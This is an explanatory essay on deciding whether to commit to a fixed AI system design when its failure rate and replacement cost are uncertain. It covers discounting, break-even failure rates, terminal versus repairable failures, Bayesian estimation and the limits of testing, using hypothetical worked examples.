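# Committing to One AI System Design When Its Failure Rate and Replacement Cost Are Uncertain

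## What the decision is and what has to be known

An organisation that buys an AI system for long service makes an investment decision under uncertainty. A hospital group, a carmaker or a tax office picks one design now, expects to use it for years, and will pay heavily if it later switches to another. When it chooses, it does not know how often the system will fail. Tests before purchase help, but they may last only weeks and cover a limited range of cases, so they will probably not reveal a failure that happens once in five years of service.

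A buyer can overpay for a safer design to prevent failures that would rarely have happened, or choose a cheaper design and lose more through failures than it saved. It can also delay the choice to learn more, and meanwhile go without the system or keep using the old one. The decision depends on how the cost of failures over the years of service compares with the cost of moving to a design that fails less often. Most of the difficulty is in estimating these two costs.

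### The quantities

A fixed design is an AI system whose model, hardware or architecture nobody can change once it is in service without replacing the whole system. It is like a household boiler, which an engineer can repair but cannot turn into a heat pump. Repairing a fixed AI system means restarting it, correcting its output or compensating whoever it harmed. Afterwards it is as likely to fail as before, unless the people around it use it differently. Ordinary software is easier to fix because a programmer who finds a bug can often remove it.

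A commitment is a design choice that costs much more to undo than to make, such as the choice of a tattoo.

The failure rate, written λ (lambda), is the expected number of failures per year of service. A boiler that breaks down on average once in five years has λ = 0.2. The *Glossary* in the Idaho National Laboratory's handbook on reliability data defines the rate over a short stretch of time Δt, in which the expected number of failures is approximately λΔt. *Repairable systems, non-repairable populations and lifetime distribution models*, from the US standards institute NIST, reserves "failure rate" for first failures among items that nobody repairs. For items that are repaired and run again, it uses "rate of occurrence of failures" instead. A buyer who compares a vendor's figure with its own incident log should therefore check that both count the same thing.

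The decision also requires a definition of failure. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, defines it as any underperformance relative to the function that the system's makers set at the start. By that standard, a model that sorts emergency patients might fail every day, but it might fail only once in several years if the hospital counts only errors that injure someone. Either definition works in the calculation, as long as the failure rate and the loss per failure cover the same events.

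The article also uses the "bathtub curve" from engineering, in which failures are frequent at first, level off during the useful life and rise again as the equipment wears out. An AI system does not wear out physically, but its performance can decline as the data it receives drift away from its training data. A constant failure rate λ describes only the flat middle of the curve.

The service life, written T, is the number of years the organisation plans to use the system. Calendar years can mislead, so reliability engineers work with exposure time, the time during which a failure could happen. Idaho National Laboratory insists on stating the units of exposure time, for example years in which a reactor was running rather than calendar years. A model that runs forty hours a week has about a quarter of the exposure of one that runs day and night.

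Replacement cost, written C, is everything the organisation spends or loses in moving to another design, including testing, approval and interruption. For example, a household replacing its boiler pays for the new boiler and the fitter, and goes without heating for a few days.

A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover, such as the price of the old boiler. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant. The plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, the owner will gain little by selling it to another steel company, which faces the same weak market. Before an AI buyer signs, it can still avoid the price of a design, so that price belongs in the comparison. After it signs, the money is sunk, and only future costs should count when it decides whether to keep the system.

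Expected value is an average over outcomes, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5, although its holder will receive either $500 or nothing.

Present value is what a future sum is worth today. At 10 per cent interest, $110 a year from now has a present value of $100, because $100 in the bank today would grow to $110 by then. Pindyck uses the example of a factory that earns $100 now and $100 every year after that, forever. At 10 per cent, that income is worth $1,100 today. Discounting also reduces the present value of future losses and replacement costs. At the same rate, a replacement that will cost $10 million in five years has a present value of about $6.2 million.

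In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 to build and its expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so under the textbook rule the firm should build it. Pindyck argues that this rule fails when the firm cannot get its money back and could have waited, because being able to decide later is itself valuable. Economists call this ability a real option.

The last two terms describe what the buyer believes about the failure rate, λ. A prior is the buyer's probability distribution for λ before new evidence, and a posterior is the distribution after it. For example, a household might base its prior on having read that its boiler usually breaks down once in five years. If the boiler then breaks down twice in the first winter, the posterior shifts towards a higher rate but still reflects what the household read. The belief is a distribution because the buyer does not know λ. Even if it did, chance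 would still decide whether the failure came in the first year or the ninth.

### How hard the choice is to undo

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Baley and Blanco (2024), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, model it as the gap between what a firm pays for capital and what it gets on resale. If a machine costs $100 and resells for $100, the owner loses nothing by reselling it. If it resells for $60, the owner loses $40. If nobody will buy it, the purchase is fully irreversible. Pindyck notes that even computers and office equipment, which almost any firm could use, resell for well below their purchase price even when new. Regulation can also make a purchase harder to reverse by stopping an owner from selling an asset and moving the money elsewhere.

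*Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) models a firm that buys capital when the return on it rises above an upper limit, sells when the return falls below a lower limit, and otherwise does nothing. Even if the selling price is only slightly below the buying price, both limits are closer to where they would be if selling were impossible than to where they would be if the firm could resell at the full purchase price. The firm adjusts its capital as needed, whereas an AI buyer makes one large choice, so the result applies only by analogy. It is still a reason not to treat a moderate replacement cost as negligible.

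Few organisations resell AI systems, so undoing the choice of one mostly takes work. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), grades an agent's actions by how hard they are to undo, which suits this case better. Some actions change nothing outside the agent and need no undoing. Others have an exact inverse, which is usually easy to carry out. Some have no inverse but may still be possible to compensate for, which takes effort or resources that can't be avoided once the action has happened. The rest can't be compensated for at all. According to the paper, the only way to make undoing easier is to change the tools beforehand, by making actions reversible by default or by delaying the irreversible ones. A buyer of a whole system is in much the same position, because it has to pay at the start for most of any ability to reverse the choice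 later.

AI commitments span the whole range. In the table, "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour.

| Commitment | What undoing it takes | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|
| A model called through an interface | Direct the software to another model and test again | Low |
| A model built into workflows | Rebuild instructions, data connections and checks; retrain staff | Moderate |
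| A certified model in a medical device | Verify and validate the new model, document the change, obtain any approval the rules require | High |
| A computer built into a vehicle | Swap the unit in every vehicle, if a newer one fits | High, and it grows with the fleet |
| Weights fixed in a chip | Make a new chip and install it | Very high |
| Openly released weights | Nothing works: other people hold copies | Impossible |

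A customer who calls a model through an interface, as in the first row, can leave cheaply but cannot stay as long as it likes. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for a specialised variant, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster retirement. The minimum in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* is 60 days. The provider therefore partly determines how long a model stays in service, and the customer has to budget for replacements it did not ask for.

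These forced changes are more expensive for customers who have built on top of the model. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the workflow automation company Make, warned that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date until its owner switched to another model. Sometimes providers shut down the surrounding tool as well. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists Agent Builder, which the company deprecated on 3 June 2026 and plans to shut down on 30 November, and advises users on moving their work elsewhere.

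How much a workflow ties its owner down depends on how the owner built it. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, measures this as ρ, the share of later AI progress that an installed system can take in without a second round of sunk implementation costs. A fixed design has a ρ near 0. In one worked case, Tewari puts today's AI at 1 and expects 1.8 in the next period. With everything else equal, deploying at once is worth −0.098 if the system captures a fifth of the improvement and 0.358 if it captures four fifths. Tewari, who works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so the results show the direction of the effect but not its size.

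Certification also raises the cost of replacing a system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the steps for assessing a safety-critical system, from hazard analysis through verification and validation to certification. These include documenting every change, even maintenance. Formal proof methods do not scale to large neural networks, so verification has to rely on testing, and much of that testing must be repeated for a new model. Yet owners of these systems often have good reason to change them. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that learned from one university hospital's patients and then makes more errors at a hospital with a different mix of patients. They also hold that a system working in an open environment has to keep adapting to new conditions.

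### Repairable and terminal failures

A repairable failure causes a loss, but the system can continue or the organisation can replace it. For example, if an airline's chatbot quotes a wrong fare, the airline can pay the difference and keep using the chatbot. After a terminal failure, the system cannot continue and the organisation cannot replace it. This happens when a control system permanently turns a space probe's antenna away from Earth, or when a trading system's losses bankrupt the firm that ran it. A failure can be terminal for one party but not another, since the bankrupt firm's customers may go to another firm.

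Engineering terms come close to this distinction but do not match it. ASTM (2021), a standards body, defines a non-repairable system as one that its owner discards or replaces after the first failure. A light bulb fits that definition, but its failure is not terminal because the owner can replace it.

The calculation differs for repairable and terminal failures because only repairable ones can recur. Suppose the failure rate λ is 0.5 a year and the system runs for T = 4 years. The organisation should expect λT = 2 repairable failures, and if each costs $1 million, the expected loss before discounting is $2 million. For a terminal failure, the organisation needs the probability that it happens within the four years. If the rate is constant and failures arrive independently, that probability is 1 − e^(−λT), here 1 − e^(−2), or about 86 per cent. "Lifetime risk" can mean either the expected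 loss or the probability of at least one failure, so anyone who quotes a figure has to say which. When failures are rare, the expected number of failures and the probability of at least one are nearly equal. With λ = 0.01 over the same four years, the expected number is 0.04 and the probability is 3.9 per cent.

An organisation that has repairable failures more often than it expected can pay C to switch to another design, which limits its loss from a bad choice. Switching does not limit the loss from a terminal failure, which is greater the earlier the failure happens because more years of service are lost.

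A system that cannot be repaired after it fails also provides less evidence about its reliability. Idaho National Laboratory points out that the order of failures in a repairable system can show whether it is getting better or worse, while evidence on systems that fail only once has to come from identical copies. An organisation with one system and no copies first observes a terminal failure when it is too late to use that evidence.

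### Where the tools come from

No single field covers this whole question. Reliability engineering provides λ, exposure time and methods for estimating a rate from few failures, but it usually assumes that the system has already been chosen. The economics of irreversible investment provides the concepts of sunk cost and the value of waiting, but it tends to study uncertainty about markets. In Pindyck's example, the firm does not know whether the price of its product will rise to $150 or fall to $50.

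Recent models of AI deployment come closer to covering this decision but still omit part of it. Tewari compares deploying, piloting and waiting when the buyer is uncertain how good AI will be in the next period. The model measures AI quality with a single index that combines reliability, cost, speed and security. It has no separate rate or cost for failures of the installed system, so the buyer has to work out how these affect the choice.

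A sensible first step is to use rough figures to work out how high the failure rate would have to be for the safer design to pay for itself. If the plausible rates are all far above or all far below that threshold, paying for a more precise estimate would be a waste because it would not change the choice. If they fall on both sides of it, the organisation estimates the failure rate carefully, then the replacement cost, and only then decides whether to commit, run a pilot or wait. Once the system is in service, its failure record and the price of alternatives will change, and the organisation should repeat the comparison with the new figures.

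## Comparing lifetime risk with the cost of replacement

To find that threshold, the buyer first needs to know what a design's failures will cost over the whole service life. Take repairable failures. If each failure costs L, the expected loss in a short stretch of time Δt is λLΔt. To find the present value of a loss t years from now, the buyer multiplies it by e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate, a yearly interest rate. Adding up all the stretches from the first day of service to year T gives:

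expected loss = λ · L · a, where a = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

The discount factor a is the length of service after discounting, and it equals T when r is zero. At 3 per cent over 20 years, a is about 15.04, so 20 years of failures cost as much in today's money as 15 years of failures without discounting. A spreadsheet that compounds once a year and books each loss at the year's end gives 14.88, a difference of about 1 per cent. This is far less than the error in any estimate of λ.

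Now suppose that another design never fails but costs C more. It is the cheaper choice if λ · L · a is greater than C. The two sides are equal at the break-even failure rate:

break-even rate = C / (L · a)

This formula does not contain λ, so the buyer can work out the threshold before it knows anything about how often the design fails.

### The running example

A buyer needs an AI system for T = 20 years and must choose between two fixed designs. Design A may fail, and each failure costs L = $50 million, after which A returns to service unchanged. Design B costs C = $30 million more than A and does not fail. The discount rate is 3 per cent. These figures are hypothetical.

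The break-even failure rate for A is 30 / (50 × 15.04), or about 4 per cent a year. If A fails more often than once in 25 years on average, B is cheaper.

The buyer does not know A's failure rate. It believes that the rate is either 1 per cent or 9 per cent a year and thinks the two equally likely. This could happen if everything depends on one question that nobody can settle before purchase, such as whether a rare kind of input will turn up in service. At 1 per cent, A's expected loss is $7.5 million. At 9 per cent, it is $67.7 million. The average is $37.6 million, so B is the better choice at $30 million, provided that the choice is permanent. (If the buyer could start with A and switch later, the sum would change.)

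If the buyer chooses B and A's failure rate turns out to be 1 per cent, it has overpaid by $22.5 million. If it chooses A and the rate is 9 per cent, it should expect A to cost $37.7 million more than B would have. Because the second mistake is larger, B is the better choice even if the buyer thinks the high rate is less likely than the low one, as long as the chance of the high rate is above about 37 per cent.

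### How the discount rate decides the case

At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a falls to 10.76 and A's expected loss to $26.9 million, so A becomes the better choice. A higher discount rate reduces only A's expected loss, because the buyer pays for B today but for A's failures over the next 20 years. The better choice switches from B to A at a discount rate between 5 and 6 per cent.

Other inputs can reverse the choice too. In the table, each row changes one figure in the example and leaves the rest alone.

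| Change | a | Break-even rate | Expected loss from A | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.04 | 4.0% | $37.6m | B |
| No discounting | 20.00 | 3.0% | $50.0m | B |
| r = 7% | 10.76 | 5.6% | $26.9m | A |
| T = 10 years | 8.64 | 6.9% | $21.6m | A |
| L = $35m | 15.04 | 5.7% | $26.3m | A |

An organisation should therefore settle its discount rate before it sees which design the rate favours, and check whether the rate includes inflation. The example keeps the cost of a failure at $50 million in today's prices for all 20 years, so the rate should exclude inflation. If inflation is 4 per cent, a finance department's rate of 7 per cent with inflation included is about 3 per cent without it. A buyer who puts 7 per cent into the formula and leaves L at today's prices will choose A by mistake.

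If the organisation cannot settle on one discount rate, it should calculate the expected loss at each plausible rate and average the losses, rather than average the rates first. If 3 and 7 per cent are equally plausible, A's expected losses at the two rates average $32.3 million, whereas its expected loss at the middle rate of 5 per cent is $31.6 million. The gap is small over 20 years but grows with the horizon. Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, show that uncertainty about future discount rates gives the far future much more weight than ordinary discounting does.

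The formula also assumes that λ is constant. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, treat AI systems as "better than new" repairable systems, because each new version should fail less often than the last. A fixed design gets no new versions, so it misses this improvement, but its data still drifts. If drift raises A's mean failure rate by 3 per cent of its value each year, from 5 per cent at the start to about 9 per cent in year 20, the growth exactly cancels the discounting and A's expected loss rises from $37.6 million to $50 million. A buyer who expects drift should include it in the calculation, because a constant rate would understate A's expected loss.

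### When the mean rate is enough

The buyer could have calculated the $37.6 million more quickly by multiplying the mean rate, 5 per cent, by L · a. This always works for repairable failures, because the expected loss is proportional to the rate λ. A buyer who is sure that the rate is 5 per cent therefore has the same expected loss as one who thinks 1 and 9 per cent are equally likely.

The shortcut fails if the cost of a failure depends on the rate. Suppose a failure costs $30 million if A's rate is 1 per cent and $70 million if it is 9 per cent, perhaps because whatever makes failures more frequent also makes them harder to catch. The mean cost is still $50 million and the mean rate is still 5 per cent, but the expected loss is now $49.6 million. The buyer has to multiply rate by cost within each case and then average the results.

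The mean rate also doesn't show how widely the actual loss may vary. If A's rate is known to be 5 per cent, the expected number of failures in 20 years is one, and the probability of four or more is 1.9 per cent. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, the expected number is still one, but the probability of four or more rises to 5.4 per cent. Four failures would cost $200 million before discounting. A government might treat that loss as one bad outcome among many, but a company that would go bankrupt has good reason to pay more for B than the expected loss suggests.

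Maintenance engineers face a similar problem when they decide how long to run a machine before replacing it. They usually estimate the failure rate from a few breakdowns and then treat the estimate as exact. In *Finite-horizon maintenance under geometric-process models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) accounted for the uncertainty in the replacement decision, using failure records from aircraft air-conditioning systems. When there were few recorded failures, replacement schedules with similar expected costs could have quite different risks. They conclude that recommending a single replacement time may mislead.

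### Why the mean rate overstates the risk of a terminal failure

The relevant measure for a terminal failure is the lifetime risk, 1 − e^(−λT). Here e^(−λT) is the probability that the system survives to year T, which reliability engineers call the reliability function, as *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* explains.

Suppose now that A's failures are terminal. The lifetime risk over 20 years is 18 per cent if the failure rate is 1 per cent a year, and 83 per cent if it is 9 per cent. The buyer faces the average of these two risks, which is 51 per cent. Calculating the risk from the mean rate of 5 per cent instead gives 63 per cent, which is too high.

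The overstatement arises because lifetime risk rises more slowly as the failure rate increases. Raising the rate from 1 to 5 per cent adds 45 percentage points to the lifetime risk, while raising it from 5 to 9 per cent adds only 20. A system can fail terminally only once, so at higher rates more of the extra failures would come after the system has already failed. A curve that flattens in this way is called concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the lifetime risks at two different rates is therefore lower than the lifetime risk at the average rate.

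The true risk is lower than the mean-rate figure by about ½ · V · T² · e^(−mT), where m is the mean rate and V is the variance of the buyer's belief (the average squared distance of the possible rates from the mean). In the example, each possible rate lies 0.04 from the mean, so V is 0.0016 and the formula gives a gap of 12 percentage points, which matches the exact figure. Because the gap depends on V and on the square of T, it is widest for long commitments to poorly understood systems.

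For very rare failures, the gap between the two methods nearly disappears. If A's rate were either 0.01 or 0.09 per cent a year, with a mean of 0.05 per cent, both methods would give a lifetime risk of about 1 per cent. The curve is nearly straight near zero, so the mean rate is enough to estimate the lifetime risk.

The gap can change the choice of design. If a terminal failure costs L whenever it happens, its expected loss in today's money is:

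expected loss = L · λ / (λ + r) · (1 − e^(−(λ + r)T))

Suppose the failure costs $65 million. If the buyer uses the mean failure rate, the expected loss is $32.4 million and the buyer chooses B. Averaging the expected loss over the two possible rates gives $26.6 million, which makes A cheaper. Treating the cost of failure, L, as fixed is a simplification, since an early terminal failure costs more than a late one.

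This should not reassure a cautious buyer that an uncertain design is safer than a familiar one with the same mean failure rate. The 51 per cent figure averages a fairly good case and a very bad one, and the buyer will be in one of them for 20 years.

### Beliefs that cover every possible rate

Most buyers can't narrow the rate down to two values and would instead spread their belief over a range, with low rates more plausible than high ones. The exponential distribution is a simple way to represent this belief, and its only parameter is the mean rate, k. If k is 5 per cent, the buyer thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 3.5 per cent, with a 45 per cent chance that it exceeds the break-even rate of 4 per cent and a 17 per cent chance that it exceeds 9 per cent.

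Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what this belief implies about survival, though for a different purpose. He wanted to explain why people and animals give delayed rewards less weight in a pattern that standard theory did not predict. A promised reward may vanish before it arrives, just as a system may fail before the end of its service life, so the same mathematics covers both. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set out the steps. For each possible rate λ, multiply the survival probability e^(−λT) by the weight that the belief gives to that rate, (1/k) · e^(−λ/k), and add up the products over all rates from zero to infinity. The result is:

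probability of survival = 1 / (1 + kT)

In the example, kT = 1, so the lifetime risk is 50 per cent, close to the 51 per cent for the two-rate belief. The table compares lifetime risks for three beliefs that share a mean rate of 5 per cent.

| Belief about the rate | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 5% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
| 1% or 9%, equally likely | 34% | 51% | 65% |
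| Exponential, mean 5% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

A buyer can use the exponential distribution for convenience, or choose a more general one. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/β, and the probability of survival is 1 / (1 + T/β)^α, which reduces to Sozou's formula when α = 1. Raising both parameters in proportion keeps the mean the same but represents a buyer who is more certain of the failure rate. At α = 4 and β = 80, the mean is still 5 per cent and the lifetime risk over 20 years is 59 per cent, close to the 63 per cent for a known rate.

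Sozou assumed that the person awaiting the reward is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about its expected value. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extended his account to people with other attitudes to risk and found that the pattern of discounting then depends on those attitudes. A buyer's attitude to risk changes how much they should pay to raise the survival probability, but not the probability itself.

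### Why failure rates seem to fall

When the rate is uncertain, the risk of failure also seems to decline as time passes. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) illustrates this with a promised payment. If the deal still stands after 80 months, the risk of it falling through was probably low all along, so it will probably still stand after 100.

The same happens in a mixed group of systems. Suppose there are 1,000 systems whose failures are terminal, half with a failure rate of 1 per cent a year and half with a rate of 9 per cent. At the start, the group fails at 5 per cent a year. After 20 years, about 409 of the low-rate systems and 83 of the high-rate ones are still running, and the survivors fail at about 2.3 per cent a year. The group's rate has fallen because most of the high-rate systems have failed, although no individual system has improved.

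The statistician Frank Proschan found this effect in real data in 1963. Pooled records of air-conditioning failures across a fleet of jet aircraft seemed to show a failure rate that fell over time, which is odd for machinery that wears. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, a reprint of the original paper) shows that each aircraft had a constant rate, and that the rate differed from one aircraft to the next.

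*On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes how Proschan reached this conclusion. His data covered 17 systems on Boeing 720s. He first tested whether the gaps between failures grew or shrank over time within each system, and found no significant trend. He then pooled the gaps from all the systems and tested whether a single constant failure rate could have produced them. The p-value was 0.007, meaning that if all the systems had shared one constant rate, a result at least this extreme would have occurred 7 times in 1,000.

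The 2007 paper also fitted a newer model to the same records. The results confirmed that failure rates differed between systems, with a typical spread of about a third of the mean, and showed a slight upward trend that Proschan's tests had not detected. Under the fitted model, a system's failure rate rises by about 12 per cent when its age doubles. The individual systems were therefore, if anything, slowly getting worse, even though the pooled data suggested that the equipment was improving.

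A vendor could mislead a buyer in the same way without meaning to. Suppose the vendor shows that customers who have used its system for five years report fewer failures than new customers do. The system may have improved, or the customers with frequent failures may have left. Only records that track each installation over time can tell these explanations apart. The buyer should not assume that its own failure rate will fall in the same way until it has seen those records.

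### Many copies of one design

Barlow, Proschan and Scheuer (1966), in *Statistical Estimation Procedures for the "Burn-in" Process*, explain that a high early failure rate may come from a few defective items in a good batch. The manufacturer therefore runs every item for a while before sale, which is called burn-in, and discards the ones that fail. This works because the items differ. Copies of an AI model all have the same weights, so a flaw in the model is present in every copy. Burn-in can find a faulty server, but it cannot separate good copies of the model from bad ones.

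For the same reason, an organisation cannot average out its uncertainty about a design by buying more copies. Suppose it runs 100 copies of design A, and each failure of a copy costs $0.5 million instead of $50 million. The expected loss is still $37.6 million. Because all the copies share one failure rate, either 1 or 9 per cent, the organisation will see about 20 failures over 20 years or about 180. If each copy's rate were drawn separately from those two values, the high and low rates would roughly balance, and the organisation would see about 100 failures, usually between 75 and 125.

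Life insurance works in a similar way. An insurer with more customers can predict more accurately what share of them will die each year, as long as its mortality table is right. An error in the table applies to every customer, so selling more policies makes the resulting loss bigger. An organisation that runs more copies of an AI system does benefit by finding out sooner which failure rate the design has.

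How much of their failure rate the copies share depends on where they run. The medical imaging system made more errors at a hospital with different patients, even though it had the same weights at both hospitals. Such differences average out over many sites. If the design's own rate is 9 per cent, and the rates at 100 sites vary around it by about a third, as much as those of Proschan's air conditioners, the average across the sites will usually lie within about 0.6 percentage points of 9. But this averaging does not reduce the uncertainty about whether the design's own rate is 1 or 9 per cent.

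Copies of a design not only fail equally often but can also fail at the same moment. If a supplier changes a data format overnight and one copy misreads it, every copy that receives the new format will probably misread it too. If 100 copies each cause a $0.5 million loss that morning, the total is $50 million. The expected loss is the same whether or not the failures are linked, because expected values add up either way. But linked failures bring the losses all at once, and an organisation with limited reserves may not be able to pay them.

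Splitting the sites between two designs would spread the risk. If each design were equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 or 9 per cent, independently of the other, the chance that every site has the high rate would fall from a half to a quarter. The expected loss would stay the same, and the organisation would have to test and certify two systems. The benefit would be smaller if both vendors built on the same model, since the two designs might then share flaws.

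### Errors that reverse the choice

One common mistake in this calculation is to compare a yearly figure with a lifetime figure. In the running example, this makes A look cheaper although B is cheaper. A's expected loss is 5 per cent of $50 million, or $2.5 million a year. B costs $30 million over 20 years, which is $2.0 million a year when divided by a.

Vendors often quote the mean time between failures, which is 1/λ for a constant failure rate λ, and buyers can misread it as a guaranteed lifespan. A design with a failure rate of 5 per cent a year has a mean time between failures of 20 years, but it has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once during a 20-year service life. For systems that nobody repairs, the equivalent term is mean time to failure, as *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* notes. Buyers can misread that figure in the same way.

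For repairable failures, the right rate to use is the mean, which is 5 per cent here. The high rate pulls the mean up because it brings most of the losses. Buyers who are unsure of a rate tend to settle on a typical value instead. Someone told that the rate is "between 1 and 9 per cent" may well choose 3, since 3 is three times 1 and a third of 9. At 3 per cent, A's expected loss is $22.6 million and A appears to be the better choice. The most likely rate and the median can mislead in the same way. Under the exponential belief, the median was only 3.5 per cent.

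B never fails in the example, but real alternatives to A do. When B can fail, the break-even rate is the smallest difference between the two failure rates that justifies paying C, which here is 4 percentage points. With A's mean rate at 5 per cent, B is worth its price only if its rate is below about 1 per cent a year. B's total cost is $33.8 million at a rate of 0.5 per cent, which is still less than A's, but $45 million at 2 per cent, which is more. A buyer who has studied A's failures closely but accepted the vendor's word on B's reliability has therefore checked only one of the two rates that determine the result.

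C should exclude sunk costs, because that money is gone whichever design the organisation chooses. Suppose the organisation has already spent $10 million adapting its operations to A. A manager may add this to B's $30 million price on the grounds that choosing B would waste it. B then appears to cost $40 million, more than A's expected loss, and the organisation wrongly picks A. If B needed $10 million of new adaptation work, that cost would belong in C, because the organisation could avoid it by keeping A. B would then really cost $40 million, and A would be the cheaper design.

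## Estimating the failure rate

In the running example, A is the better choice if its mean failure rate is below 4 per cent a year, and B is better if it is above. To estimate that rate, the buyer defines what counts as a failure, chooses a unit of exposure and collects whatever record exists. It then forms a prior, updates it with the record, and widens the resulting distribution to allow for differences between the recorded use and its own. The arithmetic is short, and most of the judgement goes into defining failure and deciding how much to widen the distribution.

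### Defining a failure and a unit of exposure

A model has no failure rate on its own, because the same output may be harmless in one setting and injure someone in another. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that hazards lie in a system's environment, which is why the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software separately. In the process the paper describes, engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and set acceptable failure rates before they verify anything.

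An AI buyer can do the same by listing the events that would cost it money or hurt someone. Omissions are hard to fix later. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents of modern aircraft to faulty safety requirements, not to software that departed from its specification. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements did not account for a fault in a single sensor. If the list leaves out a kind of failure, the estimated rate will be too low no matter how many tests the buyer runs.

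The buyer can count exposure in cases handled or miles driven instead of years. If design A handles a million cases a year, its break-even rate of 4 per cent a year equals 4 failures per 100 million cases.

Both sides of a comparison must also count the same events. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the driverless-taxi company's published crash record, gives an example. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The operator of a driverless fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, so the right comparison is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

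### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If it fails each trial with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for time. After t years without a failure, setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/t. After one failure the 3 becomes 4.7, and after two, 6.3.

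To show in this way that A's rate is below 4 per cent, the buyer would need 75 years of service, or 75 million cases, without a failure. A hundred copies could accumulate those 75 years in nine months. Their years can be added together because the copies share one failure rate, provided they do not all receive the same inputs.

The 95 per cent means that if the rate were at the bound, 95 per cent of such trials would have produced at least one failure, not that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. Ten years without a failure give an upper bound of 30 per cent a year, and a buyer who used that as the failure rate in the expected-loss formula would reject A even though the record is evidence in its favour.

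### Combining the record with a prior

To get an estimate, the buyer needs a prior. The gamma distribution is convenient here because updating it takes only two additions. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) · e^(−βλ). If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, the probability of k failures in t years is proportional to λ^k · e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives λ^(α+k−1) · e^(−(β+t)λ), which is another gamma distribution, with parameters α + k and β + t. Its mean is:

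posterior mean = (α + k) / (β + t)

The prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen α failures in β years, so the buyer can base it on the record of a similar system. Suppose A's predecessor failed 4 times in 80 years of service at other organisations. The buyer thinks the new design is similar but not identical, so they count this record at a quarter of its full weight. That gives α = 1 and β = 20, which is the exponential belief with a mean of 5 per cent from the previous section.

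The buyer now obtains ten years of service records for A itself, perhaps from twenty copies over six months.

| Failures in ten years | Posterior mean | Expected loss from A | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | $25.1m | A |
| 1 | 6.7% | $50.1m | B |
| 2 | 10.0% | $75.2m | B |

Even five clean years would bring the mean down to 4 per cent, whereas the rule of three asks for 75. The gap is so large because the choice depends on the mean, and the mean can fall below break-even long before the buyer is nearly certain that the rate has. After five clean years there is still a 37 per cent chance that A's rate is above 4 per cent. (For terminal failures the buyer needs the whole distribution, as the previous section explained.)

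The answer also depends on the prior. A buyer who thinks failure rates of 1 and 9 per cent are equally likely needs about six and a half years without a failure before A becomes the better choice. A buyer who starts with α = 4 and β = 80, which has the same mean but expresses more confidence in it, needs about twenty. It is worth running the update with two or three priors that colleagues would accept, to see whether the choice changes.

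### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Testing can realistically show that a failure rate is below 4 per cent a year, but two papers argued in 1993 that it cannot do the same for the much lower limits set for life-critical software. One was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA. Aviation's usual limit for a catastrophic failure is about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies continuously would still take about 340 years.

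Littlewood and Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that Bayesian updating does not remove the difficulty. If an assessor with no prior view of a system sees it run for t years without a failure, the posterior for its failure rate is exponential with mean 1/t. Sozou's formula then gives the chance of surviving another T years as 1 / (1 + T/t). A failure-free record therefore gives even odds of another failure-free period of the same length, and lower odds of a longer one.

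Other evidence, such as a proof about part of the software, can partly make up for limited testing. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when the required failure rate is extremely low, this evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs that the system meets it. Testing would then add little to the confidence already gained from the other evidence.

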